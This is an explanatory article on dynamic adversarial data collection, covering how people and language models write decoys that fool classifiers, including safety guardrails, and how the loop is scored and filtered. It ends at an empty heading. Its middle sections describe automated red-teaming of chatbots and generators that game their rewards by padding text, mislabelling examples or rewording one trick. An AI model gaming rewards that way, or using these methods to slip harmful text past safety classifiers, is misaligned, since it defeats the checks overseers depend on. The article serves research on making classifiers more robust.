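# Dynamic adversarial data collection: generating decoys that expose a classifier's blind spots

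## Blind spots and the loop that searches for them

Dynamic adversarial data collection is a way of building machine learning datasets in repeated rounds. In each round, people or language models write examples that a particular classifier gets wrong, others check what the right answers are, and the developers retrain the classifier on the checked examples. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) describes the method as a way to measure how good current models really are and to produce training data that targets their current weaknesses.

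### Classifiers, distributions and errors

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most compute a score for each category and output the highest-scoring one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the top two scores tie. A small edit may flip the answer for a review that scores 52% positive, which lies much closer to the boundary than one that scores 97%.

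Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until it gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples, the training data. They then measure its accuracy on test data, labelled examples kept out of training. Both sets usually come from the same distribution, or population of inputs, so they contain similar kinds of input in similar proportions.

The error set contains every possible input that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone has collected it. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for input x and y(x) is the correct answer, the error set is E = {x : f(x) ≠ y(x)}. The error rate on a distribution D is the probability that an example drawn from D falls in E. E is fixed once training ends, but the error rate depends on D, so the same classifier can score well on one population and badly on another.

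Suppose a test set holds 10,000 film reviews. In 150 of them the writer praises the film with a word that usually signals a complaint, as in "I'm mad for this movie!", an example from Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. A classifier might then produce these (invented) results:

| Kind of review | Reviews | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
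| All others | 9,850 | 59 | 99.4% |
| Praise with a complaint word | 150 | 141 | 6% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The rare kind of review makes up 1.5% of the test set, so misclassifying every one lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. A developer who read 200 random reviews would see about three of them. If the phrase became popular and such praise grew to a fifth of incoming reviews, accuracy would drop to 81% with no change in the classifier.

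A blind spot is a kind of input on which a classifier errs far more often than it does on average. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) define blind spots more narrowly, as clusters of high-confidence errors, which in their experiments means errors with a score of at least 65%. Ordinary training does little to remove blind spots. As Ettinger and colleagues point out, a rare phenomenon such as negation has only a small effect on the training loss, so a system can ignore it and still achieve a low loss.

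The fixed test set may also lack the difficult inputs altogether. *How to train your model dynamically using adversarial data* (2022), a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, uses handwritten digits as an example. Classifiers easily reach high accuracy on the standard test set but still misread digits that users draw on a screen, probably because the test set covers too few of the ways people write them.

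### The five steps

The loop goes looking for such inputs on purpose.

1. Train. The developers fit a classifier to the data they have. This is the classifier under test.
2. Challenge. A challenger, which may be a person or a language model, produces examples meant to be misclassified, and usually gets the classifier's answer back at once. Such an example is a decoy. Most decoys are non-members of a category that look like members, such as a harmless message that resembles a threat; some go the other way.
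3. Verify. Other people or models label the example independently. If they disagree with the challenger about the right answer, the example goes out.
4. Add. The surviving examples join the training data with their correct labels, and the developers may hold some back as a new test set.
5. Retrain. The developers train the classifier on the enlarged data, and the challenger starts again at step 2 against the new version.

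Without step 3, the loop would collect many mislabelled decoys, which count as classifier errors even though the classifier was right. A challenger who earns a bonus for each error has some incentive to produce them, even if only by being careless.

Step 5 makes the loop dynamic. In a static loop the challenger faces the same classifier every time, and ordinary collection has no model in the loop. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared all three over 20 rounds and tracked the fooling rate, the share of a challenger's valid examples that the classifier gets wrong. The fooling rate stayed roughly level in the static loop and fell in the dynamic one.

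### Perturbations and active learning

The term "adversarial example" comes from image classification, where it has a narrower meaning. An attacker alters the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier's answer changes. For text, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that the change must keep the original's meaning and grammar and arouse no suspicion in a reader. Such a change stays close to an existing example, and attackers usually assume that the correct label stays the same.

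Decoys don't have to resemble known inputs. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) allows examples from an unrestricted space, because its goal is to avoid any feasible failure, not just failures near known inputs. Someone then has to establish each decoy's label from scratch. Even a small edit may not preserve the original label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed individual words until a sentiment classifier changed its answer, and independent annotators judged that only 58% of the successful edits had kept the original sentiment.

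Like the loop, active learning repeats a cycle of choosing examples, labelling them and retraining. The developers start with a pool of unlabelled data, have the current classifier rank it, usually by its own uncertainty, and pay for labels on the top-ranked examples. Nobody writes new examples, so active learning can find only the kinds of input already in the pool. Ranking by uncertainty also passes over confident errors, which are the ones Lippmann and colleagues count as blind spots.

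### From face detectors to written decoys

The loop was used on images before it was used on language. A face detector of the 1990s slid a window across a picture and classified each patch as face or background. Almost all patches are background, and for some sliding-window detectors the ratio reaches 100,000 background patches to one object (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016, *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*). Most of those patches are easy to classify, so the detector learns little from them. In the mid-1990s Sung and Poggio therefore trained a detector on all their faces and a small random set of background patches, ran it over more pictures, added the background patches it mistook for faces, and trained it again. Dalal and Triggs later used the procedure to detect pedestrians, and it became standard as hard-negative mining. A hard negative is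 an example outside a class that the classifier scores as a likely member.

Mining works because pictures supply unlimited background patches and labeling them takes almost no work, since every detection in a picture without faces is a false alarm. With text, however, the sentence that would expose a weakness may not occur in any collection, so somebody has to write it and decide its label.

In 2017 Ettinger and colleagues turned this work into a contest, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*. Builder teams supplied systems that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Breaker teams studied the systems' output on sample data, then wrote minimal pairs, each a sentence from a real review and a slightly altered version of it. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Each of the six systems broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. The systems tended to break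 on the same pairs, which suggests that the methods of the time shared weaknesses.

Two of the four breaker teams generated their sentences by machine, with some human selection or correction. They finished last, scoring 19.3 and 7.5, while the teams that relied on linguistic knowledge scored 31.2 and 28.7. The organisers found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended an outside check for future contests. The contest stopped after one pass, and no builder retrained a system on the pairs.

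### Adversarial NLI

In 2019, Emily Dinan and colleagues went further by retraining a classifier of offensive speech. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much-copied version of the full loop for natural language inference. In this task, the classifier reads a passage, called the context, and a sentence, called the hypothesis. It labels the hypothesis "entailment" if it is definitely correct given the context, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" if it is neither.

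The writers were crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each received a context and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The interface then showed the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose the wrong label, the writer explained why it might have done so, and the task was complete. Otherwise, the writer tried again, up to a limit. Two other workers checked each apparent error, and a third broke ties.

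According to one context, for example, melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer, aiming for a contradiction, claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model predicted "entailment". One verifier agreed with the writer, another chose "neutral", and a third agreed with the writer, so the example stayed in the dataset.

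After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model and began again with new contexts. In round 1 they used BERT-Large, a pretrained language model, which they had further trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large inference datasets then in use. From round 2 on, they used the stronger RoBERTa and randomly picked one of several trained copies at each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of one copy.

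| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier under test | BERT-Large | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies |
| Data added for its training | none | fact-checking data (FEVER) and round 1 | round 2 |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to texts |
| Tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors after verification | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
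| Mean time per verified example | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |

Verification confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3. The verified error rate fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, but the model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop came from the loop. Comparing rounds 2 and 3 is cleaner. The overall rate rose slightly because the contexts became more varied, but the rate on Wikipedia contexts alone fell again, to 6.9%.

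The test sets contain only verified errors, while the training sets also contain the hypotheses that the model classified correctly, which nobody verified. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes how the designers hoped the rounds would progress. Writers would settle on the types of reasoning that a given model handles badly, such as reasoning about numbers. A model trained on those examples should improve at them, so the next round's writers would have to find other weaknesses.

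### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public platform that runs in a web browser. A writer enters an example, immediately sees the model's probabilities, and can inspect which words most influenced the prediction. Other people then verify the examples that fooled the model. The platform launched with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

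For hate speech, where the right label depends heavily on context, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of crowd workers. They retrained the model after each of four rounds. Across all rounds, verified errors made up 44% of examples for hate speech, 35% for sentiment and 34% for question answering. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these figures between tasks because the interfaces and models differed. A year later, *Dynatask* (2022) added software that lets outsiders set up their own tasks on the platform.

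### Why language models took over part of the work

Paying people to fool a classifier is expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimate that an Adversarial NLI example costs about $1.00 to write and validate, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two datasets collected in the ordinary way. They expect the cost to rise with every round, because people need more attempts to fool a better classifier and each success still needs checking.

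Harder tasks take annotators longer. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) reports how long people took to write questions that fooled a reading-comprehension model. Annotators who worked alone needed almost nine hours for 21 successes, or about 26 minutes each. Pairs needed 46 minutes of labour per success, and groups of three needed 73. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that teamwork makes annotators more efficient.

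People need few attempts to fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, human participants averaged 10.9 queries per success, while some automatic attacks needed thousands. But hours of human work cost more than queries to a small classifier. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) therefore trained a question-answering model on both machine-generated and human-written adversarial questions. The resulting model was roughly twice as hard for people to fool, and the method could make rounds faster, with less human writing in each.

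Lippmann and colleagues asked 168 paid participants and the language model GPT-3.5 to study a confident error, guess at its cause, and write new examples that share the cause. The human work cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's cost $46. Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22% on average, compared with 16% for the human examples.

The results behind these averages differed by task. On recognising paraphrases, human examples cut a BERT classifier's errors by 35%, while model-generated examples cut them by only 8%. Several participants misunderstood what to do on an inference task, and in one configuration their examples made the classifier worse.

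*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs with no new human labels. A language model writes candidates, and the program keeps those that the classifier under test gets wrong and whose intended label three judge models all confirm. It then mixes a selection of these confirmed errors with the original data, retrains the classifier, and repeats.

Cheap challengers can find mostly one kind of error, though. Pfründer and colleagues gave people and Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, up to ten tries to rewrite a statement so that a lie-detecting classifier would change its verdict. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions, after the experimenters discarded the quarter of human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original meaning. Llama made lies pass as truths in 91% of cases but made truths pass as lies in only 4%.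 A loop with Llama as its sole challenger would have collected mostly lies that pass as truths, however many examples it generated.

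## How a challenger model finds examples the classifier gets wrong

A language model acting as the challenger, often called the generator, needs a way to find texts that the classifier under test gets wrong. The simplest method is to run the classifier only on finished texts. Others start from the classifier's known errors, use its score when choosing each word, or train the generator on the classifier's decisions. These three methods usually raise the fooling rate, but they also make it easier for the generator to produce texts that fool the classifier without exposing a real weakness.

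### Prompting and filtering

The developers write an instruction, the generator produces candidate examples, each with an intended label, and a program keeps those where the classifier's answer differs from the intended label. The generator never changes. The method needs only the classifier's final answers, so it works with any classifier the developers can query.

Most of a challenger model's candidates don't fool the classifier, but the model can generate enough of them to find many that do. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this approach to test a chatbot rather than a classifier, with a separate classifier judging whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. They had a language model continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Of the half a million questions it generated, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. To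 raise the rate, they put five earlier questions into each new prompt as examples, drawing each with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is therefore picked about 3,000 times as often as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the earlier ones.

Developers can also ask models for look-alikes directly. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guardrail, a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. Its developers gave 74 open models a definition of each risk and asked for pairs of texts that share surface wording, one risky and one harmless. The harmless texts are meant as hard negatives, but the models worked from the definition, not from any classifier's errors.

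Disguise can still be very effective. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested models on maths problems rewritten as coding tasks, with light, medium and heavy camouflage. A small trained classifier recognised 12%, 0.4% and none of them as maths, while GPT-5, a far larger model, recognised 98%, 98% and 64%. The rewritten problems are supposed to remain recognisable to people, but GPT-5's 64% suggests that some of the heavily camouflaged ones may not be.

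The main problem with this kind of search is that some candidates have the wrong intended label. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, have a person review the candidates that pass the filter before they enter the dataset. Their tool, AdaTest, prompts GPT-3 with about seven existing tests on a topic and collects 25 to 150 new proposals. It runs these through the classifier and shows the user the few on which the classifier does worst. The user accepts the valid ones, which go into the next prompt. GPT-3 once proposed "I'm tired of being silenced" as a sentence that a sentiment classifier shouldn't label as negative, and the user passed over it.

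Repeating this cycle leads to examples that the classifier gets increasingly wrong. One user began with "This is not good", which the classifier gave no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the classifier gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a 0.28 probability of being positive, and eventually it gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a probability of 0.94. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an earlier testing tool, and non-experts found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface modelled on Dynabench.

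### Explaining known errors

The generator can start from known errors instead of waiting for errors to turn up. *CCISolver* (2025) describes a detector of code comments that don't match their code. In each training round, a language model receives the examples the detector got wrong and writes new ones that keep the concept but vary the content. This keeps the search close to the known errors.

The challengers in the comparison by Lippmann and colleagues also proposed possible causes for each error in two steps. Many of the errors came from two automatic attack tools, one that swaps words and one that changes characters. In the first step, abstraction, the challenger compared the original and altered texts to find a cause that might apply to other errors. It then proposed a different possible cause, a step called extrapolation. Each hypothesis led to a new labelled example.

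In one film review, the word-swapping tool replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless", which changed the classifier's prediction. A participant suggested that haphazard work can be intentional, while thoughtless work implies an unwillingness to try, and wrote a new complaint based on that contrast. GPT-3.5 extrapolated from the same review to the word "hypocrite", which may describe a character without condemning the film, and wrote a review of a film with a hypocritical hero.

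The new examples amounted to 2% of the training set. Automatic filters removed very short texts and those that didn't resemble the training data. No filter checked whether the classifier got the new examples wrong, so examples built on a mistaken hypothesis also went into training. As a baseline, Lippmann and colleagues added the same number of known errors with corrected labels. The table shows how many confident errors a BERT classifier made on test texts that the word-swapping tool had altered.

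| Task | Before | Known errors relabelled | GPT-3.5's examples | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| Film-review sentiment | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| Inference | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |

GPT-3.5's examples beat relabelling on all three tasks. But the large human lead on paraphrases depends heavily on this one combination of classifier and attack. With the character-changing tool, human examples cut BERT's errors from 936 to 802, and GPT-3.5's cut them to 882. With Llama 2 as the classifier and the word-swapping tool, human examples left 144 errors out of 301 and GPT-3.5's left 149, a small gain given that the human work cost 23 times as much.

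People did notice some things that GPT-3.5 missed. For example, one participant saw that a tool had changed the date "June 15" to "John 15", a chapter of the Bible.

These counts all come from altered test texts, and the challengers had learned from alterations made by the same tools. The results are therefore better evidence of resistance to those tools than of fewer errors on ordinary text. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about one point of its starting value.

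### Steering each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The classifier can influence which token comes next. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier this way while generating toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups with GPT-3. Many toxicity classifiers flag harmless sentences just because they mention such a group, and miss hostile sentences that contain no slurs.

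Their decoding method, ALICE, scores each candidate token as follows:

score(wᵢ₊₁) = λ_L log p_LM(wᵢ₊₁ | w₀…wᵢ) + λ_C log p_CLF(w₀…wᵢ₊₁)

Here p_LM is the language model's probability for the next token, given the text so far, and p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the *wrong* label once that token is added. The weights λ_L and λ_C were both 0.5. At each step the program keeps the ten partial sentences with the best scores and extends them.

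Suppose the prompt calls for a harmless sentence. One candidate token has a language-model probability of 0.30 and brings the classifier's toxicity score to 0.10. For another, the two figures are 0.10 and 0.60. With equal weights, the ranking follows the product of the two numbers, so the second token wins by 0.06 to 0.03 although it is the less natural continuation. (The figures are invented.)

The prompt sets the intended label and the classifier term pulls the other way. Harmless prompts should therefore give false alarms, and toxic prompts should give toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared steered and unsteered sentences from 125 prompts, with people judging the results:

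| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that fooled the classifier | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmless prompts that gave harmless sentences | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Toxic prompts that gave toxic sentences | 67.7% | 40.3% |

Steering rarely made the labels wrong for sentences generated from harmless prompts. With toxic prompts, it mostly produced sentences that weren't toxic, because the easiest way to get a low toxicity score is to write something harmless. If the labels are taken from the prompts, most of the decoys in the toxic half of the data will be mislabelled.

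Hartvigsen and colleagues took their training labels from the prompts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On three sets of human-written text, the classifier HateBERT reached 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54 after training on steered examples. The same number of unsteered examples gave 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59, so steering brought no clear benefit. A second classifier did slightly better with the steered examples. Training HateBERT on both kinds gave 0.71, 0.67 and 0.66, but the combined set was twice as large.

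Steering requires much more of the classifier than filtering does. The classifier must score unfinished sentences, which most classifiers aren't trained on, and must do so at every step. With ten partial sentences and up to 100 candidate tokens for each, a single step can require 1,000 scores. ToxiGen used ALICE, its steering method, to generate only 14,174 of its 274,186 statements.

### Tuning the generator on its successes

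None of these searches changes the generator's parameters, so it doesn't get better at finding errors with more attempts. Perez and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training their generator on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. The trained generator did about as well as the version with examples in the prompt, but its questions were less varied.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also use the failures to train the generator. It takes pairs of texts written for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one. A coefficient, β, controls how strongly the generator is kept close to its original behaviour.

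Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, used DPO to train a guardrail for Chinese. They numbered their three iterations from zero:

- Iteration 0. They trained a classifier on 405,007 labelled prompts, the seed data.
- Iteration 1. An untuned generator rewrote each seed prompt four times. They trained a new classifier on the seed data and the rewrites together.
- Iteration 2. The new classifier labelled the rewrites, and the generator gave each one a quality score from 1 to 5. From these results Yu and colleagues built preference pairs, tuned the generator, and had it write a fresh set. The final classifier learned from the seed data and this fresh set.

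The classifier's answer and the quality score together put each rewrite at one of four difficulty levels:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 3 or above | L1 | L4 |
| Quality below 3 | L2 | L3 |

The best pairs have an L1 text as the chosen one and an L4 text as the rejected one, since both are well written but only the L1 text fools the classifier. Pairs of L1 over L3 rank second. Pairs of L2 over L4 rank third, and they still teach the generator to prefer a poor text that fools the classifier to a good one that doesn't. Yu and colleagues leave out pairs of L2 over L3, in which both texts are poor.

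They also adjusted β for each batch, multiplying it by σ(R_batch)/σ(R_mean). R measures how strongly the generator already favours the chosen texts, R_mean is its running average, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. β rises when the generator has already learned the preference, which limits how much the generator changes, and falls when the pairs are hard, which lets it change more.

The next table gives F1 scores on their own test set, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of texts it flags that are harmful.

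| Classifier size (parameters) | Seed data only | With untuned rewrites | After standard DPO | After adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.80 | 77.43 | 72.57 | 82.72 |
| 4 billion | 79.89 | 85.46 | 88.45 | 89.43 |
| 8 billion | 78.87 | 84.42 | 88.85 | 89.77 |

More than half of each total gain came from the untuned rewrites, which the generator produced without any information about the classifier. Tuning added another four to five points. The new rewrites replaced the old ones, so this second gain probably didn't come from having more data. For the smallest classifier, rewrites from the generator tuned with standard DPO were worse than untuned ones.

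The test set and the seed data came from the same process, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the test set's style. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged about 76 on eight other test sets, against 69 for the best competing guardrail. But Yu and colleagues compared the stages only on their own test set. They also tuned the generator only once, so it never searched for errors in the final classifier.

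### Training both sides together

If the developers keep alternating between the two, tuning the generator against the latest classifier and retraining the classifier on the latest decoys, the procedure becomes a game. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built the guardrail DuoGuard this way and wrote the game as a single objective:

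min over p_θ, max over p_φ: E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β · KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

The generator, p_φ, rewrites a seed example into a new text x̃, which should keep the seed's label y. The classifier, p_θ, assigns that label a probability, and −log p_θ is its loss, which is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The expectation E averages the loss over the generator's texts. The generator is trained to increase this average and the classifier to reduce it. KL measures how far the generator has moved from its original version, p_ref, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized.

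For a fixed classifier, the generator's best response has an exact form:

p_φ(x̃) ∝ p_ref(x̃) · p_θ(y | x̃)^(−1/β)

Suppose two texts are equally likely at first, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.1 for the first text and 0.9 for the second. If β is 1, the first becomes 9 times as likely as the second. If β is 0.25, it becomes 6,561 times as likely. A small β therefore concentrates the generator on the texts that most fool the current classifier.

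Deng and colleagues approximate this with direct preference optimization (DPO). The generator produces eight rewrites of each seed example, and the preference pairs rank misclassified rewrites above correctly classified ones. The developers also add the misclassified rewrites to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the first synthetic batch, while German made up 35% of that batch. The classifier presumably made more errors in languages it had seen less of, so the search produced more examples in those languages.

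DuoGuard, which has half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks. LlamaGuard3, a guardrail 16 times its size, averaged 63.4. The results varied widely by benchmark. DuoGuard scored 91.7 to LlamaGuard3's 48.5 on one, but lost on two others, 82.3 to 88.4 and 70.8 to 79.0. The two guardrails had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

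Deng and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing alone, and that with a suitable β the alternating updates converge to it. The proof works with probability distributions rather than with the parameters of real networks. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, spell out the conditions for a related game on images:

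max over g, min over f: E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ · E_ref[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The generator g uses random noise z to alter a real image x by at most a distance ε. The classifier f has loss ℓ. The second term is this loss on ordinary data, weighted by λ, and it keeps f from sacrificing ordinary accuracy to do well on altered images. In DuoGuard, keeping the seed data in the training set has the same effect.

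An equilibrium exists if the loss, the distance and the set of available classifiers are all convex and the generator can represent any function within the distance limit. A set of classifiers is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. Neural networks of a fixed design don't meet these conditions. Bose and colleagues treat them as an approximation and leave open whether ordinary training would reach the equilibrium.

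According to their analysis, an ideal generator facing a classifier of unlimited capacity maximises the uncertainty about the label given the input, so it produces truly ambiguous examples. With images, the distance limit keeps the generator from changing an example so much that its category becomes unclear, but a similar limit doesn't give this protection with text, where even small edits can change the category.

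DuoGuard's reward has this weakness because each rewrite keeps its seed's label. If a rewrite of a harmful prompt turns out harmless, the generator's reward is highest when the classifier is most confidently right. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which trains a detector of false statements alongside a generator of them, had a similar problem. It runs the detector several times on each example and rewards examples that are hard but solvable. The paper reports that the generator learned shortcuts that got the reward while putting wrong labels into the data. The fix was to reward only examples that passed a validity rule.

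### Why a rewarded generator repeats itself

Even with correct labels, a generator that is rewarded for each success tends to settle on one trick, because a hundred variations on it receive as much reward as a hundred different tricks. Once a trick works, training makes it more probable, so the generator produces it more often and receives more reward for it. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier mathematical work that found that randomness falls when outputs that are already probable also receive above-average rewards.

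Perez and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, which rewards each output according to its result. With the weakest of three penalties for drifting from the original model, the share of its questions that drew offensive replies rose more than tenfold, to over 40%. But most of that increase came from one discovery, as 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

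An attacker may narrow its range of attacks even when the defender is retrained to resist them. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and a chatbot in turns, in three runs of 24 attacker updates each. Tava measured variety as the average difference in meaning between attacks with the same goal, relative to the untrained attacker. In two runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times the starting level. By the end of all three, it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 times that level, while success against the original chatbot had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The narrowing was consistent, but three runs of one pair of models are a small sample.

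The usual countermeasure is to reward variety as well as success. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a bonus for randomness and further rewards for texts that differ from earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) treats success as a constraint to satisfy rather than something to maximise, which leaves the generator more room to produce novel texts.

Generators can also exploit rewards for diversity. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a generator that raised its diversity score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text. Its developers added a length penalty and multiplied the rewards instead of adding them. When rewards are added, an attack that scores 1 for success and 0 for diversity gets the same total as one that scores 0.5 on each. Multiplying gives the first attack 0 and the second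 0.25, so the generator needs some of both to earn a reward.

In the methods that *PIPETTE* (2026) examined, generators could satisfy the diversity terms by rewording a few strategies. This is harder to catch than padding because a measure of textual difference counts each rewording as new, even though the classifier may be making the same mistake every time.

Running several kinds of search is a further safeguard. When Perez and colleagues compared plain prompting, prompting with examples, reinforcement learning and an existing set of human-written questions, none beat another on both success and variety. People also wrote offensive questions far more often (36% of the time) than the models did (at most 19%), so the two groups' questions probed different weaknesses.

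## Selecting decoys by rejection

A search returns errors in whatever proportions the generator happens to write them. The question writer that Perez and colleagues tuned, for example, kept asking about being invisible, a subject few real users would raise. Developers can correct such proportions afterwards by discarding some of the generator's texts at random, most often the kinds it writes too much of. The filter that does this is easily confused with the filter that finds errors:

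- **The error filter** keeps a text if the classifier under test gets it wrong. It requires the classifier's answer and the correct label.
- **The resemblance filter** keeps a text with a probability that depends on how well the text fits the target distribution. It requires neither the classifier nor the label.

A message that changes language at every word may fool a spam classifier and pass the error filter, even though no customer would send it. A routine question about opening hours passes the resemblance filter, but the classifier already labels it correctly. Until the discussion of introspective learning below, "target distribution" means the traffic the classifier will receive.

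### Rejection sampling

The resemblance filter rests on rejection sampling, which *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) describes as a classical way to get samples from one distribution by drawing from another. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the traffic and q(x) its probability in the generator's output. The density ratio p(x)/q(x) is how much likelier the text is in the traffic. Choose a number M that is at least as large as this ratio for every text. Then keep each generated text with probability

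a(x) = p(x) / (M q(x))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The chance that the generator writes x and the filter keeps it is

q(x) · p(x) / (M q(x)) = p(x) / M

The generator's probability q(x) cancels out, so the chance of generating and keeping a text x is p(x)/M. Since p(x) adds up to 1 over all texts, the total chance of keeping a text is 1/M. Dividing p(x)/M by 1/M leaves p(x), so the kept texts have exactly the same distribution as the traffic.

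Suppose 90% of real messages are short and 10% are long, while the generator writes 30% short and 70% long ones. The largest ratio is 3, so M = 3 is enough. Out of 2,100 generated messages, the filter keeps 700:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic, p | 90% | 10% |
| Share of generator's output, q | 30% | 70% |
| Ratio p/q | 3 | 1/7 |
| Chance of being kept | 1 | 1/21 |
| Generated | 630 | 1,470 |
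| Kept | 630 | 70 |

The filter keeps a third of the messages, and 90% of those are short, as in the traffic. But it corrects only the distribution of lengths. If all the generator's short messages are about football, all the short messages the filter keeps will be about football too.

Discarding every text whose ratio falls below a cutoff gives the wrong distribution, as *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) explains. In the example, a cutoff of 1 would delete every long message, although a tenth of the traffic is long. Rejection sampling would keep some of them, because it thins out the kinds of text that the generator overproduces without removing them completely.

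### What it costs to use both filters

Let e be the classifier's error rate on the traffic. A generated text becomes a decoy if the resemblance filter keeps it and it belongs to the error set E. The probability of this is the sum of p(x)/M over the texts in E, which is e/M. The developers therefore need M/e generations per decoy on average, or 150 when M = 3 and e = 2%. Each text x in E has probability p(x)/e among the decoys, which is its share of the errors the classifier would make on real traffic.

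In the film-review example from the first section, praise with a complaint word would make up about 70% of the decoys that pass both filters, matching its share of the errors, so the sample shows which blind spot causes the most errors. Rare errors are also rare in the sample, so developers who worry about an error that occurs once in a million messages but does great harm should choose a different target distribution.

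At these rates, collecting errors from real traffic would take less work, since the classifier mislabels one real message in 50. Rejection makes sense when real messages are private or scarce, or when finding their correct labels takes much more work than checking the intended label of a generated text.

The figure of 150 is based on an M that bounds the ratio for every text the generator might write. But the error filter discards correctly classified texts, so M only has to bound the ratio for the errors. Suppose all the errors are in long messages. The largest ratio among them is 1/7, so M can be 1/7, and the expected number of generations per decoy falls to (1/7)/0.02, or about seven. The generator's surplus of long messages, which was previously wasted, now speeds up the search.

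An ideal generator would produce only errors, in the proportions in which they occur, and none would be rejected. The search methods of the previous section move a generator towards this ideal only if they make all kinds of error more common. If a generator repeats one trick and rarely produces another kind of error, the ratio p/q is high for the second kind, which raises M. A representative sample then requires more candidates, even though the generator's fooling rate may be excellent.

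### Estimating the ratio

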